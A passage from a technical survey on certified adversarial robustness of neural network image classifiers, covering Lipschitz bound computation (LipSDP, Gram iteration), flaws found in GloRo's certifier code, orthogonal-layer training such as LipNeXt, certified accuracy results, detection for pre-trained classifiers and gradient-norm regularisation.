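| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed form | 42.8 | 0.3 s | within distance 1 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fast | 9.75 | 18 s | within distance 1 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, accurate | 0.17 | 32 s | within distance 1 |

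Sources disagree about how quickly LipSDP's computational demands grow. Xu and Sivaranjani write that the growth is exponential in depth, whereas Dirksen and colleagues call LipSDP a polynomial-time method. Xu and Sivaranjani's own timings fit polynomial growth better. With 60 neurons per layer, the per-neuron version took 28 seconds for 10 layers and 417 seconds for 25, so its running time grew roughly with the cube of the depth.

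That is still too slow for much deeper networks. One can split these into shorter pieces, run LipSDP on each and multiply the results, as Xu and Sivaranjani did with pieces of ten layers. Multiplying has the same weakness as the product bound, because at every cut it assumes that the worst direction leaving one piece is the worst direction entering the next.

### Bounds within a ball around one input

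ECLipsE-Gen-Local replaces the single large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, so its cost grows linearly with depth. It also uses the fact that many ReLU units do not switch when the input moves only a little. For a ball around a chosen input, it processes each layer in turn:

1. It bounds how fast each neuron's incoming value can change as the input moves within the ball.
2. Multiplying this rate by the ball's radius gives a range around the neuron's value at the centre.
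3. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU's slope is exactly 1 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is exactly 0. Only the remaining neurons have an uncertain slope.
4. It then chooses the weights for this layer's inequalities and condenses everything computed so far into one matrix, which it uses for the next layer.

In step 4, the accurate variant chooses a weight for every neuron, and the fast variant chooses one per layer. The third variant replaces the small program with a formula. On the chain of ten |x| blocks, with no restriction on the input, the accurate variant gives a valid upper bound of 1 (up to rounding), the formula gives a valid bound of 32, and the product of norms gives a valid bound of 1,024.

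A local bound can be much smaller than a global one just because the network is flat near the chosen input, so the 0.17 in the table is not evidence that LipSDP's 3.19 is loose. The same caution applies to Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison on a network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, where their local bound was over 10⁹ times smaller than split LipSDP's bound. On a network of the same depth with 80 neurons per layer, their local bound was larger, at 1,253 compared with 802 for split LipSDP.

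A better test of tightness is to compare the local upper bound with the gradient norm at the centre of the ball, which is a lower bound for the same constant. Xu and Sivaranjani applied this test to a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, whose product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The accurate variant gave about 85,000 at a radius of 1/5 and 0.0090 at 1/25. At 1/3,125 it gave 0.001539, which matches the gradient norm at the centre to the four digits reported, so the constant within that ball is known almost exactly. At the same radius, the closed-form variant still gave about 600,000.

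As with Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate, a smaller ball can give a tighter bound but also limits the radius that can be certified. Xu and Sivaranjani examined this trade-off on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. For each of 20 images, they used the fast variant to compute local bounds at eight radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, converted each bound into a certified radius no larger than the ball's radius, and kept the largest. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, 6.14 times the 0.0020 they obtained from the product bound.

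Most of this improvement came without using local information. The product bound for this network was 236.4. With balls of radius 1/2, the new bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, which suggests that information about each image's surroundings had no effect at that size. A bound of 59.96 makes the certified radii 3.9 times larger than the product bound does, so the smaller balls contributed only a further factor of about 1.6.

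The certificates also remain small. Their mean ℓ2 radius of 0.0122 allows a change of about three brightness steps in a single pixel. Under a PGD attack, the same network's failure rate rose only from 1.87% at a radius of 1/256 to 4.25% at 1/2, which is about 40 times the mean certificate. A stronger attack might find more errors, but the gap suggests that the certified radii are still far below the distance to the decision boundary for most images.

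Xu and Sivaranjani report that limited numerical precision sometimes prevents a semidefinite solver from reaching the optimum, particularly when some neurons in a layer have a fixed slope and others do not. Their program therefore checks whether the weights the solver returns satisfy the matrix condition, and switches to a simpler variant if they do not. This check matters more than finding the optimum, because the bound is guaranteed only when the weights satisfy the condition, whether or not they are optimal.

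### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer, which for a large matrix M has to be approximated, usually by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, rescaling each time to keep the entries from becoming too large or too small. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most, so ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ is used as the estimate of the norm.

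The spectral norm is the largest value that ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ can take for any vector v, so the estimate from a particular vector can never be too high. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that power iteration approaches the norm from below. It may never reach the norm if the starting vector is at right angles to the most stretched direction.

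A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 2. Starting from v = (0.1, 0.995), power iteration first estimates the norm as 1.01, and the next three steps give 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. A certifier that stopped at 1.19 would report radii 1.68 times those given by the correct norm. Small errors also accumulate over layers, so if each of eight norms is 1% too low, their product is about 8% too low.

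Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. At each step, it replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes the square root of that norm n times. The result is always an upper bound because each step squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step also increases the largest singular value relative to the others, which tightens the bound. For the matrix in the example, the bound is 2.24 before the first step, 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two. Stopping early gives smaller certificates, but they are still valid.

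### Three flaws in a published certifier

GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, uses the product bound both to train a network and to certify its predictions. Its published code proved exploitable. Tobler and colleagues identified three flaws in the code besides its use of power iteration.

The first was in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary size. But for a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length after one step is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added constant, so rescaling leaves the vector much shorter than the intended length of 1. The code returned a norm of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ for this layer, about 6% too low, and the error grows as the weights get smaller.

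An attacker can exploit this by choosing the weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel in the product of the norms, so the correct bound stays essentially the same. But GloRo's code computed a very small constant, which produced the false figure of 98.42% at ε = 1.58 mentioned earlier. Among the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 that the code had certified. The network's robust accuracy at this radius was therefore at most 13.18%. Someone could publish such a network as provably robust, and users who checked it with GloRo's code would get a false confirmation.

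The second flaw concerned ties. When the code compared the top logit with its rivals, it left out every logit with the same value as the top one. If all logits were equal, no rival was left, and the code certified the prediction at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Exploiting this flaw requires a crafted input instead of crafted weights. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to search for inputs whose logits were all zero, and found inputs that the code wrongly certified for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10.

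The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which cannot represent numbers very close to zero. For a network with two weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, GloRo's code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified every output at every radius. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers as bugs but regard the third as unavoidable in a certifier that uses floating-point numbers.

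### What a verified certifier fixes

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original changes the predicted class. The program uses Gram iteration and computes with fractions of arbitrary precision, so rounding cannot turn a small constant into zero. To keep the fractions short, it truncates them to 16 decimal places at each step. It adds a bound on the resulting error to the final norm and rounds square roots upwards, so that the norm is not underestimated.

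They trained three networks with GloRo's method, removed the extra output that the method adds, and compared their certifier with GloRo's code. Certified robust accuracy was almost the same under both:

| Data | Hidden neurons | ℓ2 radius | Time to compute the bounds | Verified certifier | GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 in 8 layers | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.40% | 95.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 in 12 layers | 0.25 | 20 min | 79.54% | 79.57% |
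| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 in 8 layers | 0.141 | 19 h | 35.95% | 36.17% |

The flaws therefore made little difference to networks that nobody had manipulated. They matter when the certifier must withstand an attacker who supplies the network or the input, which is the situation robustness certificates are meant for. The long computation happens once per network. After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the network's size.

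The proof covers a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and may produce slightly different logits. An output whose margin barely exceeds the required value could therefore be certified because of a rounding error in the network. Tobler and colleagues call closing this gap a key task for future work. Their program also takes some mathematical facts as axioms, including the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the two properties that make Gram iteration an upper bound. This is a much smaller concern because these are standard theorems.

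The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues say that supporting biases should be straightforward, but convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, would take more work.

### Which methods suit which networks

The product bound is the only one of these methods that extends easily to large image classifiers. It needs only one norm per layer, and Delattre and colleagues designed Gram iteration for convolutional layers. Transformers are harder. Brau and colleagues exclude attention layers from their statement that all standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant.

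LipSDP is practical for fully connected networks with up to about 25 layers of 60 neurons. Its per-neuron version took seven minutes on a laptop for a network of that size. For a network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the accurate variant of ECLipsE-Gen-Local took 24 minutes and the closed-form variant took 3.4 seconds, although the test networks had only five inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

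A local bound applies to only one image, so unlike a global constant, it must be recomputed for each image. The fast variant took about 3 seconds per bound even on the smallest random networks. At that speed, computing bounds at eight radii for all 10,000 MNIST test images would take almost three days.

A loose method can also be good enough if the network is trained to suit it. The verified certifier uses only the product bound, yet it certified 95.74% of the predictions of Tobler and colleagues' eight-layer MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. Their attacks left 97.46% of the predictions unchanged, so an exact method could have certified at most 1.72 percentage points more. The product bound was sufficient because GloRo's training had kept it small relative to the margins.

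## How are networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, and how much do they certify?

Ordinary training does not keep the product of the layers' norms small. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) measured a product bound on the order of 10⁷ for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, and 15.8 for one trained with GloRo. With a bound of 10⁷, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

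Training can limit a network's Lipschitz constant in three ways. A penalty in the loss can push the weights towards a constraint, each layer can be parameterised so that any parameter values satisfy the constraint, or the optimiser can keep the weights within the constraint at every step. All three methods also need a loss that produces large margins, because a small constant does not certify robustness on its own.

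### Penalties in the loss

Hein and Andriushchenko derived their penalty, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, directly from their certificate. The certificate divides the lead over a rival class by the largest difference between the two logits' gradients near the image, so they added the average squared difference to the training loss:

(1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k ‖∇z_j(x_i) − ∇z_k(x_i)‖₂²

Here x_1, …, x_n are the training images, and j and k run over the K classes. Adding the same slope to every logit doesn't change the penalty, which is sensible because it doesn't change any decision either. For the logits 100x + 1 and 100x from the earlier example, the penalty is zero, whereas a penalty on each logit's gradient would be large. But the penalty depends on slopes only at the training images, so a certificate still requires an upper bound computed after training.

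Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, have a penalty on the weights instead. For each weight matrix W, as Brau and colleagues describe it, the loss gains the term

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The term is zero exactly when all singular values of W equal 1, in which case the layer preserves every distance.

With the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as the Björck-Bowie algorithm, a standard way of finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

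During training, however, the classification loss also moves the weights. If it pulls a singular value upwards with slope s, the two forces balance at roughly σ = 1 + s/(4β). A larger β brings σ closer to 1, but a small excess remains in each layer, and the layers' norms multiply. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 2.65. The network's certificates can still be valid if they use the actual norms computed after training, but the certified radii will be 2.65 times smaller than those of a network with the same margins and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

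### Constraints built into the layers

Miyato and colleagues proposed spectral normalisation in 2018 for training image generators. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm before applying the matrix. The optimiser can then change the underlying matrix freely while the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1, or slightly above 1 if power iteration underestimates the norm.

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value also shrinks its other singular values. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second becomes one that preserves the first and divides the second by 4. Ten such layers divide a change in the second coordinate by about a million. The product bound is still 1, but any margin that depends on that coordinate has almost disappeared.

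Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1. Their product is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network, and only the activation functions can make it loose. Many of these networks therefore replace ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with functions that discard no values, such as MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Leino and colleagues found that MinMax gave GloRo networks substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU did.

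Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so designers train an unconstrained matrix P and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. One way to do this uses the matrix exponential. For example, let P be the 2 × 2 matrix [0.3, 0.2; 0.7, −0.4], written row by row.

1. Subtract the transpose. This gives A = P − Pᵀ = [0, −0.5; 0.5, 0], which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
2. Add up the series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + … Here A² is −0.25 times the identity, so every term is a multiple of I or of A.
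3. The first two terms give [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1], whose spectral norm is 1.118. Including the A² term brings the norm to 1.008, the A³ term to 0.998 and the A⁴ term to 0.9999.
4. The full series gives [0.878, −0.479; 0.479, 0.878], which is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal for any P and in any dimension, because its transpose, exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), is also its inverse. In the example, only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of P matters, so the four free parameters determine only one angle.

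The Cayley transform, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, replaces the infinite series with a matrix inversion. For the same A, it gives [0.882, −0.471; 0.471, 0.882], a rotation by 0.49 radians. This matrix is exactly orthogonal, but Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a rotation by 180 degrees.

Convolutions are harder to constrain, because making the small kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. One solution uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The layer makes each of these matrices orthogonal and transforms the result back. BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) builds each orthogonal matrix as I − 2P(PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ. If P has fewer columns than rows, this matrix reverses vectors in the span of P's columns and leaves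 vectors orthogonal to them unchanged.

Some layers include the activation function in the constraint. One design computes x − (2/‖P‖₂²) Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b), which is 1-Lipschitz for every P and b. For a single input with P = 1 and b = 0, it equals −|x|. The two-layer ReLU network for |x| had a product bound of 2, while this layer has a bound of 1.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal in the optimiser

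All these formulas add computation to every forward and backward pass during training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Each update to a weight matrix W, with learning rate η, has three steps.

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Remove the part of G that would stretch W instead of rotating it. This tangent projection gives g = G − W(WᵀG + GᵀW)/2.
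3. Replace W with W exp(−ηWᵀg). The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

Suppose W = I, G = [3, −1; 3, 2] and η = 0.01. The projection leaves g = [0, −2; 2, 0], and the third step rotates W by 0.02 radians. Subtracting ηg from W would also rotate it by about that angle, but would raise its spectral norm to 1.0002. After 5,000 such steps, the norm would be about 2.7.

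The exponential takes little computation because each step is small. When the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt keeps only the terms up to A²/2, which in the example raises the spectral norm by about two parts in 100 million. It keeps more terms for larger steps. To stop the errors from building up, it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. At regular intervals, it also returns to the earlier weights and applies only half of the update accumulated since then, which makes training more stable. Without the reset, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without the half-steps it fell to 72.4%.

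This method works on square matrices but not on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution acting on one channel and wrapping around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign.

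The theorem as stated is slightly too general. On a 3 × 3 image, a kernel whose only nonzero row is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances. The theorem holds if a k × k kernel acts on an image at least 2k − 1 pixels high and wide, which is usually the case.

Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix and shifts a quarter of them, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions. It then multiplies by further orthogonal matrices and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

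Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. This makes very large models feasible, but Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. GloRo's exploitable code shows that this concern arises in practice.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network that outputs the same logit for every class and every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it certifies no class because its margin is also 0. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images on which the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than √2 · ε, which is 0.20 at ε = 36/255.

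Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues, builds this requirement into the loss. It subtracts √2 · L · ε from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so the network has to classify the image correctly despite this offset. The method does not fix L in advance. Because the offset grows with L, training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing L.

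Prach and Lampert added a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax and multiplies the loss afterwards. With two classes, a margin M and an offset m, the loss is

T · log(1 + exp((m − M)/T))

The temperature T determines which images influence training most. The slope of this loss with respect to M has magnitude 1/(1 + exp((M − m)/T)). With m = 0.2 and T = 1, the magnitude is 0.52 for an image with a margin of 0.1, which is correct but not certified, and 0.47 for a certified image with a margin of 0.34. With T = 0.1, the magnitudes are 0.73 and 0.20. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on images that are not yet certified. With a high temperature, training continues to enlarge margins that are already sufficient. According to Brau and colleagues, this helps at larger radii but reduces accuracy on unaltered images more.

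GloRo treats certification as part of classification. It adds an extra class meaning "not certified". Let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i, and j the predicted class. The extra class has the logit

max over i ≠ j of [ z_i + (K_i + K_j)ε ]

The extra class's logit is the highest value a rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, if an attacker moved both logits as far as the bounds allow. If the extra class does not have the highest logit, the prediction is certified at radius ε.

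If the logits are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 and every K_i is 1, the extra logit at ε = 0.3 is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. This is below the top logit of 2.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra logit is 2.2, so the prediction is not certified. The extra class is never the correct answer during training, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises a high extra logit. If the first class is correct, adding the extra class at ε = 0.3 raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.90. The network can reduce this loss by increasing its margin or lowering its Lipschitz bound.

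Leino and colleagues prove that if one classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier can certify the same points, with the same labels, using a global constant. Certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since their ε-balls cannot overlap. The new classifier can therefore place its boundary halfway between differently labelled points and use the distance to that boundary as its score. This score is 1-Lipschitz, and it exceeds ε at every point in the set.

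The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier, or that the classifier would be right about new images. For the GloRo network on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues found a lower bound of 11.0 on the true global constant. The product bound was 15.8, so it was at most about 1.4 times the true constant. Their average lower bound on the local constants was 3.7, so local bounds might still have given larger certificates.

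### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The table shows results under ℓ2 perturbations for networks trained without generated images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. LiResNet is a larger successor to GloRo. The GloRo figures come from Leino and colleagues, and the others come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues. A dash marks a figure missing from these comparisons.

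| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | – | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 83 million | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
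| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | – | 35.5% | 22.4% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
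| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

GloRo's CIFAR-10 network had only eight layers, so its gap to the later networks is due to size as well as method. It could certify 58.4% of its answers, and 69.2% were correct under PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy lay between the two.

On CIFAR-10, most of LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet at 36/255 comes from its larger size. With a similar number of parameters, its certified accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher. The larger LipNeXt model has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added generated images to the training data, a version with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% at 36/255.

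On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model leads BRONet by 3.6 points, but training BRONet with generated images raises its result to 40.7% and cuts the lead to half a point. The difference is larger at an ℓ2 radius of 1, where a LipNeXt model trained for that radius certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 18.8%. In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

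These networks still have lower certified accuracy on ImageNet than randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 in 2019, and therefore at least 49% at the smaller radius of 36/255. But smoothing's certificates are probabilistic and much slower to compute. Leino and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds to certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set with GloRo and about ten hours with smoothing.

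### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most large models today are transformers, which pass information between parts of the input (tokens) through attention layers. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. It computes the weights by applying softmax to inner products between tokens. Both factors of each inner product come from the input, so the inner products grow quadratically with the input's magnitude.

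Two tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show the consequence. Let the tokens be a and b, and set all the layer's weight matrices to 1. The layer's output for the first token is

p · a + (1 − p) · b, with p = exp(a²) / (exp(a²) + exp(ab))

At a = 0, the derivative of this output with respect to a is b²/4 + 1/2. This is 25.5 when b is 10 and about 2,500 when b is 100, and no constant bounds it for all b.

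If the tokens stay within a bounded region, the rate is bounded too, but the bound may be large. Transformers normally keep their tokens bounded by rescaling them with layer normalisation. But Brau and colleagues note that layer normalisation can itself amplify changes without limit, because it divides by the spread of a token's values, and that spread can be close to zero.

Several designs replace the inner product in attention. Kim and colleagues used the negative squared distance between transformed tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but their bound on it grows with input length. LipsFormer uses scaled cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between tokens, and also changes the normalisation and the shortcut connections.

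As of their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. LipNeXt scales to billions of parameters by using the overall layout of modern transformers without attention.

### Certified detection for pre-trained classifiers

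Retraining is not always possible, and a 1-Lipschitz network may be less accurate than an existing classifier. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that refuses suspicious inputs. The detector counts as certified at radius ε if it refuses every adversarial example within ε of a clean image. It may also refuse some clean images, so its false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate.

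Suppose a clean image has margin q, and an adversarial example within distance ε of it has margin q′ in favour of a different class. Between the two images, the lead of the original class over the new one must fall by at least q + q′. A Lipschitz bound limits this fall to √2 · L · ε, so q′ is at most √2 · L · ε − q. The value of q is unavailable to the detector, but it is never negative, so q′ is at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below this threshold therefore catches every adversarial example within distance ε.

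When L is known, this test is algebraically identical to refusing every input without a certificate at radius ε, which GloRo's extra class already does. On SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 31.5% for their test at ε = 0.3, compared with 59.0% for a detector based on SortNet's own certified radii. This difference must come from the constants or radii that the two implementations use, not from the new lemma.

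Ordinary pre-trained classifiers have no usable global bound, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant for each input. Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. It runs a ten-step gradient attack on the input, staying within distance ε. Let M be the input's margin and M′ the lead of the same class after the attack.
2. It estimates the constant as L′ = (M − M′)/(√2 · ε).
3. It refuses the input if M + M′ is at most √2 · L′ · ε.

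Substituting the second line into the third gives M + M′ ≤ M − M′, which is true exactly when M′ ≤ 0. The detector therefore refuses an input if the detector's own attack changes the prediction or produces a tie. This test is reasonable because adversarial examples usually lie close to a decision boundary, but it also refuses the many clean images that can be attacked. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught all the tested adversarial examples but also refused 29.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 92.7% at ε = 0.5.

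The second detector also moves the input to a point with a larger margin and includes that point in the estimate. Its false-alarm rates are similar to the first detector's. On a pre-trained vision transformer at ε = 0.1, it caught every tested adversarial example and rejected 3.6% of clean images. It also raises fewer false alarms when the classifier is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, adversarial training reduced its false-alarm rate from 93.6% to 32.2%.

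Zhang and colleagues describe 62–82% of the adversarial examples they tested on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network as both refused and formally certified. This certification is a much weaker guarantee than a certified radius. An example counts as certified if L′ is large enough compared with a value calculated from the clean original, which is not available to the detector in use. For the simpler detector, the condition also implies that the defender's attack has already changed the prediction, so the certificate only confirms a past detection and guarantees nothing about other adversarial examples.

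Protection on pre-trained classifiers is therefore largely empirical. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detectors and looks for wrong answers with the largest possible margin. None of these attacks got past either detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. But the attacker did not search for inputs on which the defender's ten-step attack fails, which would get past the simpler detector.

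## How does penalising the gradient norm work?

Gradient-norm regularisation adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss. It does not constrain the network's layers, and it works with any differentiable architecture and any norm.

### From the worst-case loss to a penalty

Write loss(x) for the training loss at an image x with its correct label, and g for the input gradient at x. Close to x the loss is approximately linear, so

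loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ

An attacker who may use any δ of norm at most ε can make the last term as large as ε times the dual norm of g. Writing ‖g‖∗ for that norm gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖∗

Minimising the right-hand side is ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of weight ε. In this approximation, the perturbation that raises the loss most under an ℓ∞ limit is the FGSM step ε sign(g), as it is for a linear classifier. This step adds ε‖g‖₁ to the loss, so an ℓ1 gradient penalty approximates adversarial training with one-step ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 limit, the penalty is ε‖g‖₂.

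A logistic classifier with two inputs shows how accurate the approximation is. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, and it gives the true class probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). At x = (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5, p is 0.818 and the loss is 0.201. The input gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights, or (−0.365, 0.182), and its ℓ1 norm is 0.547. The FGSM step, which is the exact worst case for logistic regression, lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, so the score falls by 3ε.

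| ε | Loss plus ε‖g‖₁ | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.749 | 1.701 |

The linear estimate is off by less than 3% at ε = 0.1, but it is about a third too low at ε = 0.5, where the perturbed input reaches the decision boundary. The logistic loss curves upwards, so a linear estimate made at x is always too low.

### From double backpropagation to a defence

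Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the penalty in the early 1990s, before the study of adversarial examples in deep networks began. They called it double backpropagation because training with it sends derivatives backwards through the network twice. They wanted better accuracy on new data and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the loss much. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) report in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the original version penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of a quadratic loss. Etmann (2019) adds in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that Drucker and LeCun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer.

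Applying the idea to deeper networks took some time. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) reports that earlier researchers struggled to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights and used approximations instead, such as separate penalties on each layer. The paper gives a general algorithm for the exact calculation.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the penalty from the min-max problem of adversarial training. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation and solved the inner maximisation for every ℓp norm. FGSM is the ℓ∞ member of the resulting family. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative, so the penalty applies to that coordinate alone. The ℓ∞ limit leads to a penalty that treats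 directions unequally. Lyu and colleagues preferred the ℓ2 member for these reasons. In practice they trained on the perturbed images and never computed the penalty, so their experiments tested one-step adversarial training.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation as a defence, with cross-entropy in place of the quadratic loss. On three datasets of small images of digits and letters, their networks stayed accurate on FGSM examples made to fool other networks, but FGSM examples made for the regularised networks themselves still fooled them. This may be partly because they chose the penalty weight that gave the highest validation accuracy on examples made for other networks.

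The explicit link between the two methods came from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM losses. With equal shares, the first-order approximation of the mixture is

½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + ε sign(g)) ≈ loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

so the weight of the penalty is ε/2. It would be ε if the trainer used only perturbed images.

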